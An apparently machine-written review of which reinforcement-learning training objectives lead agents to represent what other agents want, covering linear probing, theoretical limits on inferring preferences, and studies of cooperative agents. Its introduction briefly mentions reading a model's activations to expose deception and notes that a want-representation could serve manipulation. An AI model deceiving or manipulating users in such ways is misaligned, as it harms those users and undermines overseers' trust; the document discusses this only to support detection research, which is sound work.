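# Which training objectives make agents form internal concepts of what other agents want

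## What it means for an agent to represent another agent's wants

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more of it. When several agents share an environment, each can often do better by anticipating the others. People do this by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to one another and predicting behaviour from these, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Artificial agents may learn something similar in training, and whether they do may depend on what the training rewarded or penalised. If they do, researchers can look for it in the internal activations of the agent's neural network.

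Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have a practical stake in this. A system that only tracks what people do will serve them badly whenever they act on a mistake. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, put the need to align AI with human desires and values first among their reasons for studying theory of mind in neural networks. There is also the matter of checking. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that reading a language model's beliefs from its activations could expose deception, or a justification that doesn't match the model's real reasons. A readable variable for what a system takes its user to want would allow the same kind of check. (A manipulator needs that variable as much as a helper does, so having it is no guarantee of good conduct.)

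### Agents and training objectives

At each time step an agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities over actions. Its value function is a forecast of reward:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the current situation, the r's are the rewards at successive steps if the agent follows its policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the formal versions and the classical methods for solving them.

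An agent's hidden state is the set of activations in its neural network that carry information from input to output, or from one time step to the next. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with memory to cook soup alongside a partner in the video game Overcooked. The network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest observation, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the policy depends on hₜ alone. Anything such an agent retains about its partner from earlier in the game must therefore be in hₜ, so the hidden state is the obvious place to look for a representation of what the partner wants.

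Training adjusts the network's weights to raise or lower some quantity, called the training objective, or the loss if training lowers it. Three families of objectives matter here.

In reward-only training, every adjustment to the network comes from the agent's own reward. A policy loss makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the value function predicted. A value loss shrinks the gap between that prediction and the reward the agent actually received. Because the value function predicts only the agent's own reward, training it still counts as reward-only. The soup-making agents learned this way, with the team's soup output as their only reward.

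A reconstruction loss penalises the network for failing to reproduce the current observation from its hidden state. A simple version is the squared difference between the real observation and the rebuilt one, ‖oₜ − ôₜ‖².

A predictive loss penalises a network for failing to predict later observations or events. One example is −log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), which is large when the network gave a low probability to what happened next. Language models are first trained with a loss of this kind to predict the next word or word fragment.

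An auxiliary loss is any loss that researchers add to the reward objective in order to shape what the network represents:

L = L_reward + λ·L_aux

The weight λ sets how strongly the auxiliary loss affects training. This loss can be based on reconstruction, prediction, or other agents specifically, such as a penalty for mispredicting a partner's next action. According to Mon-Williams and colleagues, most recent work on modelling other agents uses a dedicated module with its own auxiliary objective, often a reconstruction loss.

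### What studies decode

Researchers say that an agent "models" others on the strength of very different findings. Roughly from easiest to hardest, a study might decode:

1. Another agent's position, now or shortly. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested driving networks for where surrounding vehicles would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of 64 cells. The present position is usually in the input already.
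2. Its next move, such as a turn or a grab. Momentum and habit give most of this away.
3. Its skill. The soup study decoded how fast a partner could work at each of two kitchen tasks. Speed is a lasting trait that no single frame reveals, but it says nothing about what the partner is trying to get.
4. Its current target, or intention: the particular outcome it is now pursuing. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, had three agents spread out over three landmarks and decoded which landmark each of the others ended up covering.
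5. Its lasting preference, or want: a disposition to favour some outcomes over others, which explains its behaviour across many situations. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians with fixed preferences over 24 places and trained a network to recover those preferences from past walks.
6. Its preference held apart from its belief, so that either can change while the other stays put. The same pedestrian study has a separate list of which places the walker believes to be open.

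The pedestrian network observes but does not act, and it learned from labelled examples of wants and beliefs. An agent trained on reward alone gets no such labels, and evidence about one of these systems is weak evidence about the other.

Even a result that fits this list can be weaker evidence than its label suggests. The landmark study's result looks like item 4, but part of it may be item 1. The partners' final landmarks were decodable above chance at the first time step, when there was hardly any behaviour to interpret. Much of that accuracy must come from the starting layout, since a partner standing next to a landmark will probably end up on it. Aru and colleagues list this task among those that an agent could solve by using the starting layout without inferring anybody's goal, though they don't show that the agents did so.

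### The shopper and the two stalls

A market has an apple stall on the left and a berry stall on the right. A shopper enters and walks left. She may want apples, or she may want berries but settle for apples because she believes the berry stall is shut.

Her position, her next move and her current target are the same under both stories. An observer could get all three right and still not know what she wants. Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

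P(apples | left) / P(berries, thinks shut | left) = [P(left | apples) / P(left | berries, thinks shut)] × [P(apples) / P(berries, thinks shut)]

Under both explanations, she was nearly certain to walk left, so the first ratio on the right-hand side is about 1 and her walk doesn't change the odds. Watching her every day for a year wouldn't help either, as long as she still believed the berry stall was shut. Telling her it is open would separate the two explanations, because she would keep walking if she wanted apples and turn round if she wanted berries. Knowing what an agent wants therefore helps predict its behavior in exactly those situations that differ from the ones already seen.

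In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people a scenario in which a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although that truck was not on campus. An observer that inferred what he wanted only from where he ended up would have concluded that he most wanted Korean food.

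The same walk can also suggest different preferences depending on the state of the world. In a task from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), an agent wanders through three rooms and ends at a Chinese restaurant. The route suggests a strong preference for Japanese food if the Japanese restaurant it looked in on was closed, but no clear ranking if that restaurant was open. Sometimes behaviour carries no information about a want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider a walker and a closed noodle shop. If the walker doesn't believe the shop is open, his path is equally likely however much he likes noodles.

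The remedy of changing the shopper's beliefs assumes that she acts sensibly on what she wants. A berry-lover who always avoided whatever she liked best would look like an apple-lover in every test. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that a policy can't be split uniquely into a reward function and a way of planning for it, even if we prefer simple explanations. Some assumption about rationality has to come from outside the data. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) goes further and doubts that there is always a fact about which of several equally predictive attributions is true.

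Simulations avoid part of this problem because the experimenter wrote the agents' wants and beliefs into them and can look them up. But it can still be hard to separate what an agent wants from where it is going. Suppose 95% of simulated shoppers walk to the stall they like best. A classifier meant to detect preference can then score 95% by detecting the destination instead. Only the other 5% of shoppers, who walk to a different stall, can show which of the two it detects.

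### Reading activations with a linear probe

Researchers usually decode a network's activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on them. They freeze the trained agent's weights, run the agent for thousands of episodes, and record its hidden state g along with the true answer to some question, such as which landmark a partner ended up on. The probe has one list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k, and it picks the answer with the highest score wₖ·g. Researchers train the probe on some of the episodes and test it on the rest.

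The probe is kept simple because a powerful classifier might work out the answer itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their smallest probes had 160 weights, too few to learn much about the game on their own.

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how well simpler methods would score. With three landmarks, blind guessing is right 33% of the time. But Matiisen and colleagues found that their agents developed favourite landmarks. One agent took the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict its choice almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. They therefore probed agents from a different training run, in which they had shuffled the agents' order from episode to episode. Those probes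 predicted other agents' landmarks with 50–70% accuracy, which is clearly above chance but far from reliable.

The same team trained a second probe directly on each agent's raw observation, 14 numbers giving its own velocity and position and the coordinates of everything else. This probe did worse than the one on the first hidden layer. The network has no memory, so its hidden layer can't contain information that the observation lacks. Training rearranged the information so that the answer was easier to read off. For an agent with memory, the fair comparison would be with the whole history of observations, which is harder to set up. Jeon and colleagues had driving networks with different inputs, one receiving a single time step and another five, so they compared them by how far each probe beat its own raw-input baseline. Without a baseline like this, a good score for another car's position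 may only show that the position was in the input.

The probe's own capacity also needs checking. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on a language network by giving each word a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. On real part-of-speech labels, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural-network probe 97.3%. On the random labels, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The neural-network probe's accuracy on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence that the language network represents parts of speech.

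*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another baseline, in which the probe is trained on a network with random weights. Such a probe often decodes a surprising amount. This may be the most informative comparison for determining which objective produces a concept, because the network has not been trained on any objective.

### Three tests for a concept

Interpretability researchers use "concept" fairly loosely. Bush and colleagues define it as any mapping from inputs to a fixed set of classes, such as the number of empty targets on a Sokoban board. Saying that an agent has a concept of what another agent wants should require more. It seems reasonable to test whether the want can be decoded, whether the decoding still works with new co-players and in new situations, and whether the agent uses the decoded information.

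Decoding requires beating the baselines above with a label that is the want itself. Carrying over matters more for wants than for positions, because a want by definition holds across situations. Agents can fail badly at carrying over. When Matiisen and colleagues paired one of their unshuffled agents with two newcomers that always went to fixed landmarks, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes if the free landmark was the agent's favourite, but in only 5% and 2% if it was one of the other two. The agent had fitted itself to the two particular partners it trained with. The soup-making agents were tested with partners whose speeds came from a different set than in training, which is a better test, though two of the five values occurred in both sets.

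*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that affect behaviour. Linear decoding can establish that information is usable, but establishing that the agent uses it requires changing the activations and observing what the agent does. Philosophers who have written about language models make a similar distinction. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding's criteria include that activations carry information about a property and that the system uses this information for its task. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use to call a representation belief-like, and they treat all four as matters of degree.

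In the market example, suppose a robot restocks the two stalls and gets more reward when it brings what will sell. It would pass all three tests if (1) a probe decoded "berries" from its hidden state while the shopper was walking towards the apples, (2) the same probe, without retraining, was right about shoppers the robot had never met and with the stalls swapped, and (3) overwriting "berries" with "apples" in the hidden state changed which crates the robot brought once the berry stall reopened.

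## What each training objective requires an agent to represent

A training objective determines the minimum information a network must represent. If achieving a low loss requires different outputs in two situations, the network's hidden state must differ between them. If the same output is right in both, the network can represent them identically without raising the loss, but it may still distinguish them, as networks with random weights often do. We can therefore use theory to show when an agent must represent what its partner wants, but not to show that it doesn't represent this in other cases.

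### A partner with a hidden favourite

Suppose an agent plays alongside a partner that prefers either apples or berries, with equal odds. In each round the partner starts in the middle, steps towards one of the two fruits, and returns to the middle. It steps towards its favourite with probability 0.8. The agent sees the steps but not the preference. If the first two steps both go towards the apples, Bayes' rule gives

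P(apples | two steps) = (0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

Suppose the agent now picks a fruit and scores 1 if it is the one the partner doesn't want. A blind guess scores 0.5 on average, while picking the berries scores 0.94 if the partner's first two steps both point to the other fruit. In 32% of games the two steps disagree and the odds return to even, so the average over all games is 0.80. If the agent is scored on something unrelated, such as reaching a switch, knowing the partner's favourite doesn't raise its score.

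An agent trained to predict the partner's next step, by contrast, does better if it remembers the first two. Remembering them raises the probability it gives to another step towards the apples from 0.5 to 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76, which reduces its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.79 bits. This gain doesn't depend on the agent's reward. Remembering doesn't help an agent trained to redraw the current frame, because the partner is back in the middle and an apple-lover looks the same as a berry-lover.

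| Objective | Ignoring the two steps | Using them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking the fruit the partner doesn't want | 0.5 points | 0.94 points |
| Reward unrelated to the partner | no change | no change |
| Predicting the next step, under either reward | 1 bit of uncertainty | 0.79 bits |
| Redrawing the current frame | no change | no change |

### Reward

The fruit game hands out points often. When rewards are rare, an agent trained on reward alone may learn nothing from the others around it. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a novice that must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, with no reward until the goal. An expert opens the door while the novice watches. A standard policy loss changes the novice's weights θ along the gradient

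∇J(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the novice gave to the action it took, and Rₜ is the reward it collected from then on. If the novice doesn't reach the goal in that episode, every Rₜ is 0 and so is the whole sum. The demonstration leaves the weights exactly as they were.

Learning values instead of a policy helps only briefly. In Q-learning, the network outputs Q(s, a), a forecast of the reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. Training pulls it towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted best forecast for the next situation s′. As long as no reward arrives, the forecasts fall towards zero, and the target for the open door becomes 0 + γ · 0 = 0. A network that outputs zero everywhere meets this target without any information about which situation follows which, or about what the expert does.

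This derivation covers only the period before the first reward. Once the novice has reached the goal, gradient updates strengthen any feature that helps it get there again, which could include the expert's movements. But a long wait for the first reward may damage the agent's representations. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) trained agents with memory on 20 grid-world tasks that gave a reward only on completion. Without an auxiliary loss, the agents' hidden states lost rank during training, meaning they varied along fewer independent directions.

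Frequent rewards leave a different gap. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a wrong model of the environment is as good as the right one. Planning with values repeats one calculation, the Bellman update:

T[v](s) = E[r + γ·v(s′)]

The Bellman update takes a guess at the value of each situation and computes a better one from the expected reward and the expected value of what comes next. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they give the same updates for all of them. In the fruit game with the unrelated switch, a model in which the partner steps at random is value equivalent to the true one. Grimm and his co-authors consider this an advantage because an agent with limited capacity shouldn't use it on things that don't affect its choices.

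They also calculated how quickly this freedom runs out. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions, the set of acceptable transition models has dimension at most

|S| · (|S||A| − mk)

Only the true model remains when m = |A| and k = |S|. An agent can therefore ignore less about its partner as its tasks become more varied, but an agent with one reward may be able to ignore a great deal.

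The same reasoning applies to a hidden state. According to Ni and colleagues, a representation that keeps only what the agent needs to maximize reward can merge two histories if every available action has the same best achievable future reward in both. For example, an agent that scores by taking the unwanted fruit must distinguish the history "apples, apples" from "apples, berries", because choosing berries is worth 0.94 after the first and 0.5 after the second. The representation can merge these histories if the agent scores by reaching the switch instead.

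Training seems to push networks with memory to encode what an ideal observer would believe about the parts of the environment that matter to the task. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) used Q-learning to train such networks in a T-shaped maze. The agent saw at the start which way the treasure lay and had to remember it down a long corridor. They estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and an ideal observer's belief about the agent's position and the maze layout. Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one disappear when the other is known. In a 50-cell corridor, the best agents reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67. They then added variables that drifted at random and had no bearing on the treasure. During training, the hidden state's information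 about the maze rose and its information about the drifting variables fell, and both trends continued long after the agents were acting optimally.

The hidden state still held irrelevant information. With four drifting variables, it held more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. The wants of a partner that doesn't affect reward are also irrelevant, so a probe might well find them in an agent trained only on reward. That finding would not be evidence that training on reward caused the agent to represent them.

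Whether an agent needs a model of others to earn reward therefore depends on the game. In the soup-making study, for instance, the reward depended on how well the agent worked with its partner. In *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma with Incremental Rewards*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in an evolutionary model, where strategies spread through a simulated population according to their payoffs. Strategies that involved reasoning about others' beliefs and intentions prevailed, provided that the players were imperfectly rational and unsure about higher gains later on. This shows only that payoffs can favour such reasoning, not that gradient descent would produce it, because the model selected among fixed strategies.

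### Reconstruction

A network can satisfy a reconstruction loss by keeping enough of the current observation in its hidden state to rebuild it, without remembering earlier steps. Ni and colleagues proved that in a fully observed environment, a representation that allows perfect reconstruction also has every other property they studied, including being able to predict what comes next and which action is best. This holds because the current observation contains everything relevant. When a partner has a hidden want, the environment is no longer fully observed, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

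When the network is too small to copy everything, the loss favours the details that would add the most error if they were wrong. Squared error adds up over pixels, and in an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a partner 4 pixels high and 4 wide takes up 16 of the 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%. Blurring the partner therefore adds little error compared with losing the pattern on the floor. Which fruit the partner likes best changes no pixel in the current frame.

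A network that only copies its partner's position can still preserve evidence about the partner's favourite. If the partner didn't return to the middle after each step, its position would show how many more steps it had taken towards the apples than towards the berries. A probe could then decode the favourite well above chance, even though the network represented only where the partner was standing.

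Ndousse and colleagues point out that an agent can rebuild the current frame without knowing how the world changes or what other agents do, though in their experiments this objective still helped novices learn from experts. The objective also may not determine what information the network keeps. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) mentions this problem for variational autoencoders, which learn to rebuild their input from a compressed code. Earlier work had shown that the usual objective for these networks doesn't by itself control what the code contains.

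The other terms in the loss also matter. Many agents known for reconstructing their observations also learn to predict their own next hidden state and reward, as Ni and colleagues show in their comparison of methods. If a probe found a representation of what a partner wants in one of these agents, the prediction terms would more likely be the cause than reconstruction.

### Prediction

A predictive loss gives the watching novice something to learn from. Ndousse and colleagues add the average error in forecasting the next frame:

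J = (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

To predict its environment well, the novice has to predict what the expert does, because the expert is part of that environment. If the expert opens the door and the novice didn't predict it, the error changes the network's weights, even without a reward or labels showing which pixels are an agent.

Forecasting a move is still a long way from representing a want. The want becomes useful because it is a hidden common cause of many moves. In the fruit game, the probability of a series of steps m₁, m₂, … is

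P(m₁, …, m_T) = Σ_w P(w) · Πₜ P(mₜ | w)

where w is the partner's favourite. Once w is known, earlier steps reveal nothing more about the next one. While it is unknown, all of them are evidence. Each step towards the apples multiplies the odds of "apples" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each step towards the berries divides them by 4. After two steps towards the apples they are 16 to 1. A network can therefore replace its whole record of the partner's steps with a single running number, which is exactly its evidence about what the partner wants.

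Under Ni and colleagues' general condition, a hidden state is fully predictive if, given that state and the agent's action, the rest of the history does not improve the forecast of the next observation. After "apples, apples", the next step goes towards the apples with probability 0.76, and after "apples, berries", with probability 0.5. A fully predictive hidden state must therefore differ between these two histories, whatever the agent's reward is.

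If the apples are always on the left, the running number could be a tally of steps to the left rather than of fruit, and it would predict just as well. If the fruits swap sides between rounds, only a tally by fruit predicts the partner's choices. If there are ten fruits and the partner chooses between a different pair each time, a ranking of the fruits predicts the choice even for pairs the network has never seen. So the more varied the partner's situations are in training, the more a predictive loss pushes a network to represent lasting preferences rather than habits.

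What an agent must represent also depends on what its network predicts. Some agents learn to predict their own next hidden state instead of the next observation. A hidden state that never changes would be perfectly predictable, so researchers combine this loss with reward. The network must then keep what it needs to predict reward and its own later hidden states, but it need not represent a partner that has no effect on reward. Ni and colleagues proved that a representation that can predict both observations and reward is also self-predictive, and that a self-predictive representation contains enough information to choose the best action. Neither implication holds in reverse.

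Rakelly and colleagues compared three objectives based on mutual information, written I. Here Zₜ is the representation at time t and Aₜ is the agent's action:

- forward: I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Zₜ, Aₜ), predicting the next representation from the present one and the action
- state-only: I(Zₜ₊ₖ ; Zₜ), the same without the action, k steps ahead
- inverse: I(Aₜ ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), working out which action led from one representation to a later one

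The paper calls an objective sufficient if the representations that maximise it never merge two states in which some action has different optimal values under any reward function. Only the forward objective was sufficient. The inverse objective was not, even with added information about the immediate reward.

They tested this in a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They first trained representations on 50,000 random moves, then froze them and trained an agent on top. The inverse objective captured the fruit's position poorly, and the agent that used its representation learned more slowly and ended up with a lower score. The fruit falls by itself, so its position doesn't help predict which way the paddle moved. Other agents also mostly move by themselves, so an inverse loss can leave out any part of their behaviour that the agent doesn't influence. The state-only objective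 left out whether the agent's own gripper was open.

The positive result for the forward objective assumes that the current state contains everything needed to predict the future and that the training data cover every state. If partners wore badges showing their favourite fruit, a representation sufficient for any reward would have to encode the badge, but the theorem doesn't cover favourites that the current state doesn't show.

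Prediction also has a drawback, because much of what an agent can predict doesn't matter to its task. Ni and colleagues added 16 to 256 numbers of random noise to the observations of simulated walking robots. As the noise increased, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted their own hidden states. Agents trained on reward alone did worse than both. Grimm and colleagues proved that when models have limited capacity, the one that best fits the observed transitions may give wrong values, even when another model of the same size would give exactly the right ones. A small predictive network could therefore use its capacity on traffic and weather and fail to represent the partner's favourite, even where the reward depends on it.

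### World models in general agents

An agent with a single reward can ignore whatever that reward ignores. An agent that can pursue many different goals has much less freedom. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that receive a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices alone determine every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

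√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8, n = 51 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.08.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Say we want to know how often pressing a button opens a gate. We give the agent a goal that requires it to turn left or right and then press the button N times. If it turned left, it succeeds if the gate opens at most k times, and if it turned right, it succeeds if the gate opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the direction that is more likely to succeed. As we raise k from zero, its choice switches from right to left near the typical number of openings, and dividing that number by N gives the probability without anyone having to look inside the network. However, the result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state while we can learn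 nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices.

The theorem doesn't show that a sufficiently general agent must know what its partner wants, even though the partner is part of the environment. It assumes that the agent sees the full state, and the paper leaves open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A partner with a fixed preference violates this second assumption, because no sequence of actions can make a partner who prefers apples prefer berries instead.

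*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the first of these assumptions for agents with δ below one half, including agents that sometimes act at random. But the goals still refer to true states, including ones the agent can't see, so the agent may reach a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if goals refer only to observations.

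A more basic difficulty is that both theorems are about transition probabilities. Even if they fully applied to the fruit game, they would show only that the agent knows how apple-lovers and berry-lovers move, not that it works out which one it is playing with. In Cifuentes's proof, the optimal agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, without inferring anything from what it observes.

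An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt may be more relevant to representing what other agents want. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. This takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. Telling the shopper in the market that the berry stall is open is one such change. However, the theorem isn't about other minds, and it too would apply only to agents that succeed across many such changes.

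### What perfect prediction leaves open

Suppose a network trained with a predictive loss forecasts its partner's behaviour as well as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann start from this point and prove that a person's policy has no unique split into wants and planning. They write the policy as π = p(R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns wants into behaviour.

For any reward function R, some planner fits the observed policy π, because a planner can ignore R and output π. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Any planner and reward that fit must together produce π, so the pair can't be much simpler than π itself, and some absurd pairs are almost that simple. One describes a person who wants nothing and follows π regardless. Another describes a person who gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. A third reverses the sign of the reward in the sensible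 explanation and uses a planner that minimises it, and this is about as simple as the original.

More data can clear up many ordinary ambiguities about preferences, such as the one about the shopper and the shut stall, but the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains no matter how many markets we observe. It could also lead to poor outcomes, because whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

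The fruit game avoids the problem by including an assumption that the partner steps towards its favourite with probability 0.8. If that probability were 0.2, berry-lovers would behave like the apple-lovers in the example. A predictive loss can force a network to tell the two kinds of partner apart, but it can't make the distinguishing variable mean "likes apples" rather than "dislikes apples and keeps walking towards them". This ambiguity doesn't affect forecasts of the next step, but it determines whether an agent meant to bring the partner the fruit it wants is usually right or usually wrong. The meaning has to come from labels or from an assumption about how rational the partner is. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

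The simplicity argument concerns one person's policy, and it applies somewhat differently to a network that predicts many partners. If the partners all plan in roughly the same way but like different things, storing one shared planner and a short list of each partner's tastes takes less space than storing a separate policy for each. Predictive training can therefore favor separating wants from planning, at least when the partners are numerous and varied. It still wouldn't determine whether a partner likes or dislikes something, because reversing every taste and the shared planner together leaves all the predictions unchanged.

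## What probes find in agents trained on reward alone

By the argument above, an agent trained only on its own reward must represent what a partner wants if its best action depends on that. Several research groups have trained agents this way, or nearly so, and then probed their hidden states for information about the other players. They decoded which landmark a teammate would end up on, how fast a cook worked, who was carrying a flag, and which buildings the enemy would soon destroy. None of them tried to decode a lasting preference. In most of these games they couldn't have, because all the co-players wanted the same thing and a probe can't learn to decode a label that never varies.

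### Three agents and three landmarks

In an early study, Matiisen and colleagues trained three agents to cover landmarks without colliding. The reward was higher the closer each landmark was to its nearest agent, and lower for every collision, so an agent did well by heading for a landmark that no other agent would take. The researchers probed each agent's policy network, which saw only that agent's own observation. During training, each agent also had a value network that saw the observations and actions of all three agents, but every adjustment to the policy network still came from the reward.

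The probe reached 50–70% accuracy on the first of the network's two hidden layers. It was less accurate on the second layer, and on the chosen actions it barely beat the 33% expected from guessing. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer is used more for choosing an action and so loses some of the information about teammates. This pattern could arise if the network computed where the other agents were going, used the result, and then discarded it, or if the first layer computed distances for many purposes.

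In the 2022 journal version, Matiisen and colleagues report 55–80% accuracy and interpret it more cautiously. They say the early accuracy may come from assuming that each agent goes to its closest landmark. They also point out that a linear probe can't compute distances from raw coordinates. This weakens the comparison with the raw observation, because the hidden layer could do better just by encoding how close each agent is to each landmark.

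Accuracy stayed below 100% even in the last steps of an episode, when the teammates had almost reached their landmarks. According to the journal version, this is because an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free. Its reward doesn't depend on which teammate takes which of the other two.

That explanation suggests a higher baseline than 33%. Suppose a probe could read only the agent's own target, which was generally easier to decode than anyone else's. If the three agents end up on different landmarks, the agent's own target rules out one landmark for each teammate, and a guess between the remaining two is right half the time. This guess is less accurate when two agents end up on the same landmark, which happened often. Still, the agent's own plan could largely explain the lower end of the 50–70% range, while the upper end requires more information, such as distances.

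Raw accuracy is misleading for the unshuffled agents, because they had favourite landmarks. A measure from *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study that probes reward-trained agents for a hidden state of their task, corrects for this:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For the agent that took the same landmark 99% of the time, a probe that always names that landmark has a recovery of 0. For the shuffled agents, whose most common answer was right about a third of the time, accuracies of 50% and 70% correspond to recoveries of roughly 0.25 and 0.55.

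Favourites also remove the need to infer anything. If a teammate always goes to landmark 3, training can build that fact into the weights, and the agent never has to look at what the teammate is doing. The journal version compares four ways of training, first with the teammates an agent trained with and then with two partners that each head straight for a fixed landmark. The figures are the share of episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks:

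| Training | Familiar teammates | Fixed-landmark partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 31% |
| Several versions of each agent | 61% | 30% |
| One network shared by all three | 33% | 38% |
| Shuffled order | 43% | 40% |

Shuffling changes which observation slots describe which teammate from one episode to the next, so an agent can no longer rely on a rule like "the teammate in the second slot goes to landmark 3". Training several versions of each agent didn't help with the unfamiliar partners, because the versions still developed favourite landmarks. Meeting many partners seems to be of little use if an agent can predict their targets without looking at them.

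### Cooking with partners of different speeds

Mon-Williams and colleagues varied the partners from the start. In their version of Overcooked, a partner had two waiting times, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving soup. A partner with a waiting time of 9 could act only about once every nine steps. The learning agent couldn't see these waiting times, but it had an extra action that set which of the two tasks the partner worked on. Its best action therefore depended directly on a hidden trait of the partner. For example, a partner who was slow with onions and quick with bowls should be serving.

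Recurrent agents trained under three conditions in each of five small kitchens. The first agent trained with partners of many speeds and could assign their tasks. The second trained with a single partner. The third trained with the full range of partners but couldn't assign tasks. For the first third of training, agents also earned small rewards for steps such as putting onions in the pot. These extra rewards make learning easier, but the agents still trained on reward alone and never had to describe their partners.

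They then paired each agent with unfamiliar partners, for 20 episodes per partner, and trained linear probes to decode the partner's speed at one task from the agent's hidden state, averaged over the episode up to a given time. The number of partners is 46 in the main text and 24 in the appendix. The lower number fits the design better, since five possible waiting times for each of two tasks allow only 25 combinations.

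At the first step, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, as expected, because the agent had seen nothing yet. Accuracy then rose in all three conditions. It was highest for the agent that had met many partners and could assign their tasks, lower for the agent that had trained with one partner, and lowest for the agent that couldn't assign tasks. Mon-Williams and colleagues show these accuracies only as curves, using a score that gives near misses more credit than larger errors.

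The first agent behaved accordingly, giving partners more time on whichever task they did faster, and it made more soup than either the single-partner agent or an agent without memory. The researchers also trained an agent with partners whose speeds sometimes changed partway through an episode. They then tested it with partners that were quick at the first task until step 300 and quick at the second from then on. After the change, soup production recovered, the agent moved the partner to the other task, and its hidden states shifted towards those it had with partners that were quick at the second task. This is good evidence that the agent kept track of its partner's abilities throughout the episode instead of judging them once early on.

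The probing was less strict than it may appear, because the probe was tested on the same partners it was trained on, though they were new to the agent. For each combination of speeds, the researchers trained the probe on 16 episodes and tested it on the other 4, so it could have learned to recognise two dozen particular partners. Leaving some combinations out of the probe's training would have tested whether the hidden state contains speed in a general form. The random-number baseline is also a weaker comparison than a probe of an untrained network, which the paper doesn't include.

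### Diversity and influence

The agent without influence came last, which is odd because it met the whole range of partners, while the single-partner agent never had any reason to learn that partners differ. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent learns to model its partners when it can influence what they do. This fits the theory, because an agent that can't assign tasks has fewer decisions that depend on its partner's speed.

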